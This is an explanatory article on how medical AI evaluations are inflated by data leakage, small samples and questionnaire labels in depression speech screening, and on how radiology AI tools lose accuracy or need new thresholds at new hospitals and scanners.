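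Menne, Dörr and colleagues (2026), in *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, asked 64 patients with depression and 71 healthy volunteers at two German clinics to describe one good and one bad event from their lives. Software computed more than 80 measurements from each story. Some concern timing, such as the number of pauses. Others describe the voice, such as jitter and shimmer, tiny irregularities in pitch and loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next. A few come from a transcript, such as how varied the vocabulary is.

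While telling the negative story, patients paused for a total of 47 seconds and volunteers for 17. Patients also repeated a larger share of their words, which the researchers link to rumination. But patients spoke more than twice as many words, and anyone repeats a larger share of words in a longer story.

Other tools add text and video. *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening* (Hamza-Cherif and Settouti, 2026) describes one that uses all three sources. One program turns what the person said into numbers that represent its meaning, another tracks 68 points on the face and the direction of gaze, and a third measures the voice. Separate models then estimate the probability of depression from each source, and the tool averages the results.

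Like hundreds of other studies, that one used DAIC-WOZ, a collection of interviews with 189 people. The interviewer, Ellie, was an animated character, and a hidden person controlled what she said. Each participant also filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire with eight questions about the past two weeks, such as how often the person felt down or slept badly. Scores run from 0 to 24, and researchers usually count 10 or more as depression.

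### How the answers reach the model

The simplest form of data leakage in this field is having the same speaker in both the training and test data. Researchers often cut each interview into many short pieces and then assign the pieces at random to one set or the other. A model can then learn to identify a speaker's voice and link it to that speaker's depression label, without learning anything about depression.

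Ishimaru, Okada and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Depression and Its Severity Based on Multiple Audio Features*, measured the effect of having the same person's speech in both the training and test data. They took 6.6 million sets of voice measurements, each from a single moment of speech, from 185 DAIC-WOZ participants. In one test they split the sets at random, as earlier studies had done. In the other they put all of each person's speech in either the training data or the test data.

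| | Same speakers in both | Separate speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 94.5% | 24.9% |
| Share of non-depressed speech wrongly flagged | 2.2% | 24.2% |
| PPV | 94.8% | 29.9% |
| F1 for depression | 94.6% | 26.5% |

F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) in one number. When the training and test data came from separate speakers, the model flagged about a quarter of the depressed speech and almost the same share of the non-depressed speech. Its PPV was 30%, about what random flagging would give, because 29% of the speech came from people with depression.

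Ishimaru and colleagues still conclude that the model could detect a relapse in patients whose voices it was trained on. The experiment doesn't support that, because each patient's training and test pieces came from the same interview, with the same mood and the same microphone. Detecting a relapse would involve a new recording made months later, after the patient's condition had changed.

This mistake is common. Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, excluded 32 evaluations from their review because the same person's speech was in both the training and test sets. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, examined 119 published evaluations of models that detect schizophrenia from brain waves and found leakage in 74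 of them. The median accuracy was 97% in the evaluations with leakage and 86% in those without.

Leakage can also come from augmentation, which means making artificial training examples from real ones. One method, MixUp, blends the measurements of two people. If a team creates the blends before setting aside the test group, some blends will contain measurements from people in that group.

Hamza-Cherif and Settouti compared a correct and a leaky way of blending data from 180 DAIC-WOZ participants, 56 of them depressed. They set aside 36 people for testing and made 250 blends, each from one depressed and one non-depressed person. In the correct version, both people came from the training group. In the leaky version, the program checked only that the first person did, so the second could be in the test group. On average, that would put about 40 blends containing a test participant into the training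 data. About half of all blends were at least 90% one person, and each blend took the label of whoever contributed more. Some of the 40 were therefore close copies of a test participant, with that person's correct label.

The researchers scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for depressed people and the F1 for everyone else. Across four versions of the tool and five random splits, the leaky procedure raised this score by 27 to 33 percentage points. For the version that used text and video, it rose from 0.52 to 0.82. The leaky procedure usually had fewer blends, and it also used some of them to choose its settings, but those differences can hardly account for 30 points.

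A team can also leak test labels by tuning on them, even if the model never trains on a test recording. If a team tries all 46 thresholds from 0.30 to 0.75 on its 36 test participants and reports the best result, that threshold suits those 36 people partly by chance and will probably do worse on the next 36. Using test results to choose a model or decide when to stop training causes the same problem. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti searched the same 46 thresholds but chose one using a separate group of participants. They were less strict in choosing the program that reads the transcripts, because they compared five candidates partly on held-out participants from the same collection, a limit they acknowledge.

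Choosing the measurements before splitting the data has a similar effect. Racz and Csukly tested this on three sets of brain-wave recordings. Selecting measurements using everyone's labels, instead of the training group's alone, raised the models' accuracy by 7 to 10 points.

Ellie's questions are another source of leakage in the DAIC-WOZ interviews, because the hidden operator heard each answer before choosing what she would ask next. If a participant mentioned seeing a therapist, for example, the operator might have Ellie ask when the diagnosis was made. A model that reads the whole transcript can learn that this question goes with depression and score well without using anything the participant said. Antibiotic orders caused a similar problem in version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, since they too came from someone who already suspected the diagnosis. Burdisso and Villatoro-Tello had raised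 this concern about DAIC-WOZ, and Hamza-Cherif and Settouti responded by removing Ellie's lines from the text. That may not fully solve the problem, since a participant's reply can reveal the question.

With these leaks closed, the tool did little better than chance. In five-fold cross-validation, where each participant is in the test group exactly once, the tool using text, video and voice had a macro-F1 of 0.53. Tossing a coin for each participant would give about 0.48. The tool flagged 41% of the depressed participants and 33% of the others. Of those it flagged, 36% were depressed (the PPV), compared with 31% of the whole group, so a flag gave a clinician almost no information about whether a participant was depressed.

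The results were better on 86 people from E-DAIC, an extension of DAIC-WOZ in which software controlled Ellie. The full tool had an AUC of 0.68 there, and a text-only model had 0.71. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti don't call this external validation, because the two collections share a questionnaire and a style of interview. They also had to leave out the rest of E-DAIC because it reuses the DAIC-WOZ interviews, so a team that trained on one collection and tested on all of the other would be training and testing on some of the same people.

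### Why small studies report high figures

Muntean-Codrea and colleagues reviewed 37 evaluations, which had a median of 118 participants; 13 had fewer than 100. All 37 kept the speakers in the training and test data separate. Among the evaluations that reported an AUC, the median was 0.86 and the highest was 1.00. Only 12 evaluations tested the model on an independently collected dataset, and only three took place in an ordinary clinical or community setting.

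Small samples inflate accuracy figures partly through overfitting, which is hard to avoid when a model can choose among 80 or 300 measurements and has only 100 people to learn from. Careful cross-validation corrects for much of this inflation, but not for a pattern that holds only at one clinic.

Chance and selective publication also raise the published figures. Suppose 20 teams each test a model whose true AUC is 0.65 on 20 depressed and 20 healthy people. With so few people, most results would fall between 0.48 and 0.82, and the best would be around 0.81. If only that team publishes, readers see 0.81. With 500 people in each group, the best result would be about 0.68. The same inflation occurs when a single team tries 20 versions of a model and reports only the best.

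Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*, show how a team can avoid reporting a chance result as a finding. They recorded pregnant women across the United States and analysed 316 of them. Before the study they named one main test, which was whether a recording of the woman reading aloud, combined with data about her neighbourhood, could predict a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more. The AUC was 0.49. They also tried every combination of four speaking tasks and four definitions of depression, using two ways of building the model. The best AUC was 0.57, which looked statistically significant by itself but not after they corrected for the number of attempts, so a team that reported only that combination would have published noise. When they repeated the search with small changes in method, individual AUCs moved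 by up to 0.08.

They also checked for leakage by shuffling the labels, so that there was nothing real to learn, and running the same program again. An AUC well above 0.5 would have shown that answers were leaking. The AUC was 0.508 with shuffled labels and 0.505 with the real ones.

### The same speech model at a second clinic

A study without obvious leakage can still give a figure that doesn't hold elsewhere. In 2024, several researchers who had worked on the German storytelling study published a speech model built on data from 96 people at the university hospital in Aachen, 44 of them depressed. They tested each person with a model trained on the other 95 and got an AUC of 0.93.

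In the 2026 study, Menne and colleagues trained models on the Aachen recordings and tested them on 39 people at a clinic in Oldenburg, 20 with depression and 19 without. They compared speech with two simpler sources of information: demographic data (age, sex and years of education) and the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II), a questionnaire that patients fill in themselves.

| Information used | AUC at Oldenburg | 95% range | Sensitivity | Specificity |
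|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.63 | 0.52–0.75 | 95% | 32% |
| Speech, adjusted for age and education | 0.59 | 0.43–0.74 | 65% | 53% |
| Age, sex and education | 0.67 | 0.50–0.84 | 65% | 74% |
| BDI-II | 0.82 | 0.67–0.94 | 55% | 100% |
| BDI-II and speech | 0.83 | 0.67–0.95 | 70% | 84% |

The speech model flagged 19 of the 20 patients, but also 13 of the 19 healthy volunteers. Differences in shimmer between the two sites help explain the false positives. At Aachen, shimmer averaged 12.7% in volunteers and 14.7% in patients during the bad story, so higher shimmer was associated with depression. At Oldenburg, the patients also averaged 14.7%, but the volunteers averaged 16.9%. A model that had learned the Aachen pattern would tend to classify the Oldenburg volunteers as depressed.

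Depression can't plausibly raise shimmer in one German city and lower it in another, and Menne and colleagues think the recordings explain the opposite results. Aachen used an iPad and Oldenburg a Samsung tablet, and neither site fixed the distance between the speaker and the microphone. The participants also differed, as the volunteers averaged 42 years old in Oldenburg and 26 in Aachen, and the Aachen patients were more severely depressed. Total speaking time and pauses were more consistent between the sites than shimmer was.

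These figures are rough because the sample has only 39 people, and one patient more or less changes the sensitivity by five percentage points. The range for speech, 0.52 to 0.75, is far below 0.93, so the fall is hardly in doubt. The ranges are too wide to show whether speech is any better than age, sex and education. The ranges for speech and the BDI-II also overlap, so the questionnaire's lead is likely but not certain. The ranges account only for chance differences in who was in the Oldenburg sample, and a third clinic with another tablet could give a different result.

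The 0.63 may even be slightly too high. The researchers tried five kinds of classifier for each source of information and reported the one with the highest AUC. If they ranked the classifiers by their Oldenburg results, that would be a mild case of tuning on test labels.

Combining speech with the questionnaire raised the AUC by only 0.005. Menne and colleagues see a benefit in the increase in sensitivity from 55% to 70%, while specificity fell from 100% to 84%. But a clinic could also trade specificity for sensitivity by lowering the questionnaire's cut-off, without recording patients' speech.

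*Validation of Machine Learning-Based Assessment of Major Depressive Disorder* (Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues, 2024), a larger German study, gives a steadier estimate. It used 550 telephone interviews with 267 patients, held during hospital treatment for depression and at follow-ups up to 12 months later. The researchers kept the speakers in the training and test data separate. Trained interviewers decided who was currently depressed using the SCID, a structured clinical interview that is the usual research standard for diagnosis.

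The speech model had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 62%, an average of 66%. The PHQ-9, which is the PHQ-8 with an added question about suicidal thoughts, averaged 73% on the same two measures. Models that combined speech with a questionnaire or rating scale averaged 73% to 76%. This was a harder test than telling patients from healthy volunteers, because everyone in the study had been diagnosed with depression when they joined or in the six months before. It is also closer to how a clinic might use such a tool, to notice when a former patient relapses.

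### Questionnaires as the reference label

The SCID takes a trained interviewer and a lot of time, so most studies use a questionnaire as the reference label instead, as DAIC-WOZ does. A questionnaire measures how many symptoms a person reports, and a high score can come from grief, illness or poor sleep. Wiley and colleagues cite pooled studies in which the PHQ-9 had a sensitivity and specificity of 85% each when compared with a clinician's interview.

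Errors in the PHQ-9 therefore distort the measured accuracy of any tool tested against it. A tool that reproduced the questionnaire's results perfectly would appear 100% accurate in its developers' paper, but it would miss 15% of the people an interview identifies as having depression. A tool more accurate than the questionnaire would look worse than one that copied it, because every case where it corrected the questionnaire would count as an error. For this reason, Muntean-Codrea and colleagues left out of their review every dataset that relied on questionnaires alone, including DAIC-WOZ.

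Even the questionnaire labels aren't always consistent. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti found that 20 of the 275 E-DAIC records had an official label of "not depressed" despite a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more. They relabelled all 20, so studies that kept the official labels were testing against slightly different ones.

The choice of questionnaire can determine whether a tool appears to work. Wiley and colleagues built their own model and also tested one from Kintsugi, a Californian company that had trained it on about 863 hours of calls from about 35,000 people. They ran Kintsugi's model, unchanged, on recordings of 136 pregnant women. Each woman had filled in two questionnaires, the PHQ-8 and a modified version of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, which doctors use during and after pregnancy.

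| Speakers | Reference label | AUC | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136 pregnant women | PHQ-8 | 0.510 | 0.411–0.609 |
| The same women | Modified Edinburgh scale | 0.645 | 0.541–0.744 |
| Adults in DAIC-WOZ | PHQ-8 | 0.706 | 0.620–0.785 |
| Adults in E-DAIC | PHQ-8 | 0.708 | 0.627–0.789 |

The first two rows use the same women, recordings and model, and differ only in the questionnaire. Wiley and colleagues suggest that pregnancy explains the different results. The PHQ-8 asks about sleep, tiredness and appetite, which pregnancy changes even in women who aren't depressed, while the Edinburgh scale asks more about mood. Kintsugi's scores correlated most strongly with the question about crying (0.26) and hardly at all with the PHQ-8's physical symptoms. Pregnancy would also explain why the model did better against the PHQ-8 in other adults, whose tiredness and poor sleep are more often signs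 of depression.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers didn't plan the comparison in advance. The difference between the two AUCs was 0.135, with a range from 0.019 to 0.248, so the true difference could be very small. The website also offered the same four answer options for every question on the Edinburgh scale, instead of the original's specific options for each question, so the usual cut-off may not apply. Of 17 links between the model's scores and individual questions, only the one with crying remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

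The two figures of about 0.71 are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they are close to being one measurement. E-DAIC has only 86 participants who weren't in the original interviews, so at least 133 of the 219 people in the last row come from the earlier collection.

Wiley and colleagues report that the distribution of scores from Kintsugi's model looked the same whether the AUC was 0.71 or 0.51, so a clinic couldn't have noticed the model failing by watching its output. But a simple classifier distinguished the pregnant women's recordings from the DAIC-WOZ interviews with an AUC of 0.89. A tool could in principle use such a check to warn that a recording is unlike those in its training data.

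### Kintsugi and the FDA

Kintsugi, founded in 2019, wanted its software to run in the background of telehealth calls, analyse 20 seconds of speech and alert the clinician to signs of depression. According to Failory's *4 years in limbo*, a newsletter article about the company's failure, a large peer-reviewed study found a sensitivity of about 71% and a specificity of about 74%. Both are lower than the PHQ-9's 85%.

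To sell the tool for screening, Kintsugi sought clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through De Novo, its route for new kinds of device. Kintsugi's *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a set of slides on the FDA's website, describes a study that compared the tool with the SCID-5, the current version of the structured interview and a better reference label than a questionnaire. BiotechHunter's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study*, a copy of the study's public registration, lists a target of 1,000 participants and planned dates from March to November 2025.

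The slides report few results. They give a lower bound of 75% for both sensitivity and specificity, but do not make clear whether the tool had reached it or was required to. They also state that 35% of results were indeterminate, meaning the tool gave no answer. Accuracy figures for such tools normally cover only the people who get an answer, so the sensitivity among all depressed patients would be lower.

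In February 2026 Kintsugi announced that it was closing. Its founder, Chang, wrote in *Kintsugi's Next Chapter* that the company had spent $30 million and would release its core work openly. That release let outsiders like Wiley and colleagues test the model, although the open version may differ from the one in the FDA study.

Accounts differ on whether Kintsugi ever filed its De Novo application. The slides refer to the study "in its FDA De Novo submission", which suggests that it did. But their timeline lists only four preparatory meetings, one a year from 2022 to 2025, and the last was about the design of future studies. Failory reports that the company had spent more than $16 million on the FDA process and needed another $1 million to $4 million to finish. BiotechHunter's undated copy of the registration lists the study as recruiting, though such entries can be out of date.

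Later reports don't establish whether the FDA was reviewing an application from Kintsugi or had never received one. Hart, in *It’s not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, an article for The Verge, wrote that the company had failed to secure clearance, and AI Directory reported that clearance didn't come in time. Both statements would be true in either case. Chang mentions neither a filing date nor a refusal. The timeline and the remaining costs make it more likely, though not certain, that Kintsugi closed before it filed a complete application. There is no sign that the FDA found the tool inaccurate.

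### Where nobody fills in a questionnaire

Questionnaires were at least as accurate as speech models in every direct comparison above, but they help only if someone uses them. Kintsugi said that fewer than 4% of US primary care visits include depression screening. Bauer and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 20% of practitioners systematically tracked their depressed patients' symptoms. According to Wiley and colleagues, only about half of depression cases during pregnancy are identified before the birth, and fewer than 10% get adequate treatment. A voice tool adds no forms and could run during a call that would happen anyway.

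Kintsugi argued that a tool that gives an answer for 65% of patients would still screen about 15 times as many people as a system that reaches 4%. That comparison does not account for how many people are screened correctly, and it assumes that every clinic would turn the tool on.

A fairer version of the argument treats the voice tool as a way to decide who gets a questionnaire. Suppose 1,000 patients call a clinic and 100 of them are depressed. The tool gives an answer for 65% of them, with 75% sensitivity and specificity, and the unclear results fall evenly on both groups. It flags 49 people with depression and 146 without. If all 195 then fill in a PHQ-9, it should find about 42 of the depressed patients. Giving the PHQ-9 to 195 patients chosen at random would find about 17, and screening 4% of patients would find three or four. Giving it to everyone would find 85.

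So voice screening could help a clinic that has time for 200 questionnaires but not for 1,000, if the tool performs as well on the clinic's patients as it did in its own study. The Kintsugi model had an AUC of 0.51 against the PHQ-8 in pregnant women. With that AUC, flagged patients would be no more likely to be depressed than the rest, and the 195 questionnaires would find about 17 depressed patients. Even a tool that performed as well as in its study would miss 51 depressed patients, and staff might take the lack of a flag as a reason not to ask them about depression. Kintsugi's registration stated that clinicians should not use the device in place of a complete evaluation.

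Sceptics can reply that questionnaires are already easy to give, since patients can fill one in on a phone before an appointment. A clinic that doesn't screen may instead lack the staff to follow up positive results, and a voice tool would only produce more of them. But some patients leave forms unfinished, and Bauer and colleagues cite dropout rates as high as 30% at follow-up assessments.

Evidence from ordinary care could show which side is right, but there is little of it. In *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025) describe earlier research as mostly small pilot studies in highly controlled settings. They evaluated a model that uses both the sound and the content of speech, and they worked at Highmark Health, a US insurer and hospital group, and Ellipsis Health, which develops such tools. Kintsugi calls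 its tool "language-agnostic" in its slides, but the only evaluation in Muntean-Codrea and colleagues' review that tested a model in a different language found that performance fell substantially.

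## Radiology tools at hospitals they were not built on

A different brand of tablet may partly explain why the Aachen speech model did so badly in Oldenburg. Hospitals take X-rays and mammograms (X-rays of the breast) on regulated machines, following a set procedure, so image models should transfer more easily than speech models. On average they do, but most still lose some accuracy at a new hospital. The threshold for flagging patients is often the bigger problem. A model can rank patients as well at the new hospital as it did at the old one and still flag several times as many as it should.

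### What differs from one hospital to the next

Before a radiologist sees a mammogram, the machine's software reduces the noise, sharpens edges and adjusts the contrast to suit the human eye. Companies train their AI on these processed images because hospitals rarely keep the raw ones. A change in processing therefore changes the model's input, even if the breast is the same.

Image processing varies a great deal between mammography machines. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected the settings of 498 machines in the UK. Each of the seven models ran between two and seven versions of the control software, and machines of the same model often processed images differently. One screening centre used settings that the audit found nowhere else. Siemens machines ran at between 80% and 150% of the standard X-ray dose. The images used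 to train AI tools also tend to be several years old, partly because researchers can only be sure that a scan was normal once the woman's next screening is clear too.

Hospitals also differ in their patients. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, describe a model that detects neck fractures on CT scans. On older trauma patients its sensitivity hardly changed, from 85% to 86%, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. Ageing changes the spine, and the model may have mistaken some of those changes for fractures. The test included only 50 patients without a fracture, so the true specificity could be between about 56% and 81%, still well below 94%. Disease severity also matters because of the spectrum effect described earlier. A hospital that sees advanced tumours gives a model easier cases than a screening programme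 that finds small ones.

A model can also learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. John Zech and colleagues showed this in 2018 with chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. A neural network could tell almost perfectly which system an X-ray came from. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another, so a model trained on both could score well by identifying the system. Their pneumonia model had an AUC of 0.93 on new patients from those two systems and 0.82 on patients from the third, where that clue was useless.

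Features like this are called shortcuts. Testing a model on more patients from the same hospitals can't expose them, because they work there too. Suleman and colleagues cite later work in which models could predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and those that relied most on such cues did worse in new settings.

### How large the gap is

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) gives the most cited estimate of how much performance drops on outside data. The review covered studies from 2015 to early 2021 that reported a model's results both on data from its original source and on outside data. Of the 86 algorithms it found, 70 (81%) did worse on the outside data. On a scale from 0 to 1, such as the AUC, 42 of the 86 (49%) lost at least 0.05 and 21 (24%) lost at least 0.10. No feature of the studies' design was associated with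 the size of the drop, so a hospital can't tell from a paper's methods which tools will perform as well on its own patients.

The outside test sets were usually smaller, which makes individual drops less certain. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that publication bias is also possible, in which case performance on outside data is worse than the published results suggest. They also advise caution about models that did better on outside data, since leakage or an unusually easy test set could explain the improvement.

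Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found a similar pattern in an overlapping set of papers. They compared internal and external results for 77 studies published between 2015 and 2019. Performance was 6% lower on average in the external results, and the change ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. In 60 of the 77 studies the loss was 10% or less.

There is little newer evidence. Suleman and colleagues searched for papers from January 2022 to June 2025 and included six studies of CT or MRI models. Only four of the six reported an AUC, and the median loss among them was about 0.03. This might mean that models now transfer better, but four results are too few to establish that. Suleman and colleagues discarded 211 of 318 papers at the first stage because those papers included no external validation.

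In one of the six studies, a model that finds multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans had an external AUC of 0.836. When its developers added artificial lesions to the training images, the external AUC rose to 0.933.

### When the radiologists do worse too

A model may score lower at a new hospital because the cases there are harder for anyone. *An interpretable ultrasound-based deep learning system for early breast cancer* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually good test of this because it also measured radiologists' performance on the outside data.

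They developed their model with ultrasound images from three large hospitals in Hebei province, China. The outside images came from two other hospitals, where women at raised risk had attended a cancer screening programme. Five radiologists rated a sample of cases from all the test sets without the model's help.

| | Original hospitals | Shijiazhuang (screening) | Xingtai (screening) |
|---|---|---|---|
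| AUC of the image model | 0.953 | 0.809 | 0.803 |
| Average AUC of five radiologists | 0.919 | 0.751 | 0.670 |

The model lost about 0.15 at each outside hospital, while the radiologists lost 0.17 at one and 0.25 at the other. The model did better than the radiologists at every hospital. A reader who saw only the first row would conclude that the model had failed to transfer. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in equipment, scanning procedure and patients. The radiologists' results suggest that much of it came from the patients, since lesions found by screening are often small and hard to classify. Poorer images could also have made the task harder for both.

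The Xingtai figures are rough because only 71 of the 1,562 images there showed cancer, and at about 16 images per woman, those probably came from four or five women. The Shijiazhuang set is several times larger, and its results are in the same direction.

Wu and colleagues' complete tool, BrcaDetect, also uses the radiologist's own rating of the lesion, along with facts such as age and family history. Its AUC fell from 0.989 to 0.826 and 0.851. Some of that drop must come from the radiologists' ratings, which were also less accurate on the screening patients.

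Human readers of the same images are also a useful control when a model gets worse at a new site but they do not, as happened in Aberdeen. The cause is then probably something that affects only the model.

### A threshold that would have recalled half the women

In UK breast screening, two people read each woman's mammograms, and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. If they see something suspicious, they recall the woman for more tests. Researchers at the University of Aberdeen and the local health service, NHS Grampian, tested whether an AI called Mia could do the same job. Its maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies, supplied the threshold above which Mia would recommend recall. Kheiron's staff ran the software on scans from 55,916 women screened between 2016 and 2019, without seeing who had cancer. The results appeared in 2023.

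Mia had an excellent AUC of 0.95, but at the preset threshold it would have recalled almost half of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. The researchers then gave Kheiron about 16,000 of the scans, including those of 200 women with cancer, so the company could set a threshold for Aberdeen.

With the new threshold, Mia's monthly recall rate on each mammography machine ran at 8% to 13% and then jumped to between 24% and 39%. The researchers traced the jump to the dates when engineers had upgraded the machines' software. Mackenzie and colleagues say that the upgrade changed the sharpness of the images in a way that people could hardly see. The first human reader's sensitivity was 85% before the upgrade and 88% after it, and specificity was 95% and 96%, so the women hadn't become harder to assess. Kheiron therefore set a threshold of 0.27 for scans taken before the upgrade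 and 0.43 for those taken after it.

The table gives the results for the 45,444 women whose scans the company had not used to set thresholds.

| | Preset threshold | Local thresholds | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Sensitivity | 98.3% | 91.4% | 86.1% |
| Specificity | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |
| PPV | 1.4% | 4.7% | 10.7% |

With the preset threshold, about 70 women would have been called back for tests for each one with cancer. Local thresholds cut that to about 21, but Mia's recall rate was still more than double the first reader's and above the 9% that the UK programme accepts. The researchers concluded that Mia would be best used alongside a human reader, which the vendor also advises. With the local thresholds, Mia also caught 47 of 138 interval cancers (cancers that appear between screenings), so some of the extra flags were for cancers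 that both human readers had missed.

The AUC did not reflect the high recall rate because it depends only on how the scores are ranked. A scanner that raises every woman's score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged but puts far more women above the cut-off for recall.

### Choosing a threshold for each machine

Even a modest shift in an AI's scores can change how many patients with a disease it misses. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* compared one AI on two manufacturers' machines. The AUCs were 0.93 and 0.92, but at the same threshold, sensitivity was 90.1% on one machine and 81.8% on the other.

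Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found a much larger shift at six screening sites in Switzerland. They ran ProFound AI, a commercial AI that gives each woman a score from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from three kinds of machine. The best threshold across all the machines was 23. They then worked out the best threshold for each machine separately.

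| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Women flagged at a shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity at the shared threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Best threshold for the machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Sensitivity at that threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Sensitivity of the radiologists | 83.8% | 95.2% | 94.3% |

On the Philips machine, a woman with cancer was much more likely to get a low score. The threshold for that machine had to be less than half the Siemens one, and the AI still missed nearly a quarter of the cancers. Blum and colleagues suspect that the developers trained the AI on too few Philips images, since an executive told them that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The AI was licensed for all three machines anyway, and the screening programme didn't know about the difference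 until the study. Blum and colleagues raise the possibility of not using the AI on such a machine at all.

The machine-specific figures are probably a little too good, because the researchers chose each threshold and measured its results on the same women. Only 35 of the women scanned on the Philips machine had cancer, too few to choose a threshold on one group and test it on another.

Blum and colleagues chose their thresholds with the Youden index, which picks the score with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This gives a percentage point of each equal weight. Their data had about 173 women without cancer for each woman with it, so the rule allows up to about 173 extra false flags to catch one more cancer. As expected from such a rule, the AI flagged 12.7% of women even with separate thresholds, about twice the 6.3% whom the radiologists referred for discussion.

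A hospital can also set a poor threshold if the women or scans it uses to set it differ from those it screens. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) simulated this with three AI systems and Swedish screening records in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*. When they set the thresholds on GE images and applied them to Philips images, the systems caught 11% to 33% more cancers, but false positives rose by 63% to 442%. Setting them on Philips images and applying them to GE images cut false positives by 39% to 78%, but also cut the number of cancers detected by 13% to 33%. Using cancers from younger women and healthy scans from older women to set the thresholds roughly doubled false positives or raised them further. Even leaving out the small group of women with the densest breasts raised false positives by about a third.

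In Sweden, Philips machines needed a higher threshold than GE machines, while in Switzerland, with a different AI, they needed a lower one. A hospital therefore can't assume that a threshold adjustment for a scanner brand that works with one AI will work with another.

### A live deployment that needed a new threshold

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI first on old scans and then on new ones as they arrived. The old scans came from 115,973 women at five UK screening services. The AI had a sensitivity of 54% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 44% and 95.2% for the first human reader.

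Those sensitivities look poor only because the researchers counted every cancer found within 39 months, including many that may have been invisible at the time of the scan. When they counted only cancers found at screening, the same AI had a sensitivity of 91%. Schurz and colleagues found that radiologists' sensitivity in the Swedish records was 93% with one year of follow-up and 54% with three. A short follow-up makes radiologists look better in any comparison with AI because it leaves out the cancers they missed.

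The researchers then connected the AI to 12 screening sites in London between November 2023 and February 2024, where it scored scans from 9,266 women without affecting their care. They had set its threshold using scans from about 2016, aiming for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. After two weeks, the AI was recalling 11.3% of women at one service, where the first reader recalled 3.8%, and 12.3% at the other, where the first reader recalled 5.3%. After the researchers raised the threshold, the AI's rate fell to 6.7% at the first service, which just met the target, and to 10% at the second, which was still more than five points above the first reader's.

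The AUC was 0.98 in both the old and the new scans. Kelly and colleagues attribute the extra recalls to changes in the eight years between the two datasets, when hospitals replaced machines and radiologists began to recall fewer women. Even in the old scans, the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. Mia, another company's AI, also recalled too many women in Aberdeen, where the newer machine was in use.

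The researchers had to use the recall rate as a guide because they didn't yet know which women had cancers that the screening missed. A recall rate is quick to measure but can't show whether a stricter threshold is missing cancers. The live phase had only 73 screen-detected cancers, and the researchers estimated that they would need 150 to 200 to measure sensitivity to within five points in a single group of women. The recall rate also varied so much from week to week that a gradual change would have been hard to notice. The next section covers a related remedy, recalibration, which adjusts a model's scores instead of its threshold.

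### Tools that held up in prospective screening

Other AI tools have done well when screening programmes used them on women as they came in. The strongest evidence is from MASAI, a Swedish trial. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes it as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

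Earlier results from the trial showed 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers found, with no rise in false positives. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The final results therefore include interval cancers, which should fall if the AI is finding dangerous tumours earlier. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports these results. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

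AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* is based on a difference of about 11 cases, with about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other. Chance alone could easily produce a gap that size. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported screening is not worse than the usual kind by more than a margin fixed in advance, and it did. That result is valuable for a programme short of radiologists, but it doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

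The largest study is PRAIM, described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. It covered 463,094 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (range 5.7% to 30.8%). With AI support, they also recalled slightly fewer women, and the share of recalled women who had cancer (PPV) rose from 14.9% to 17.9%.

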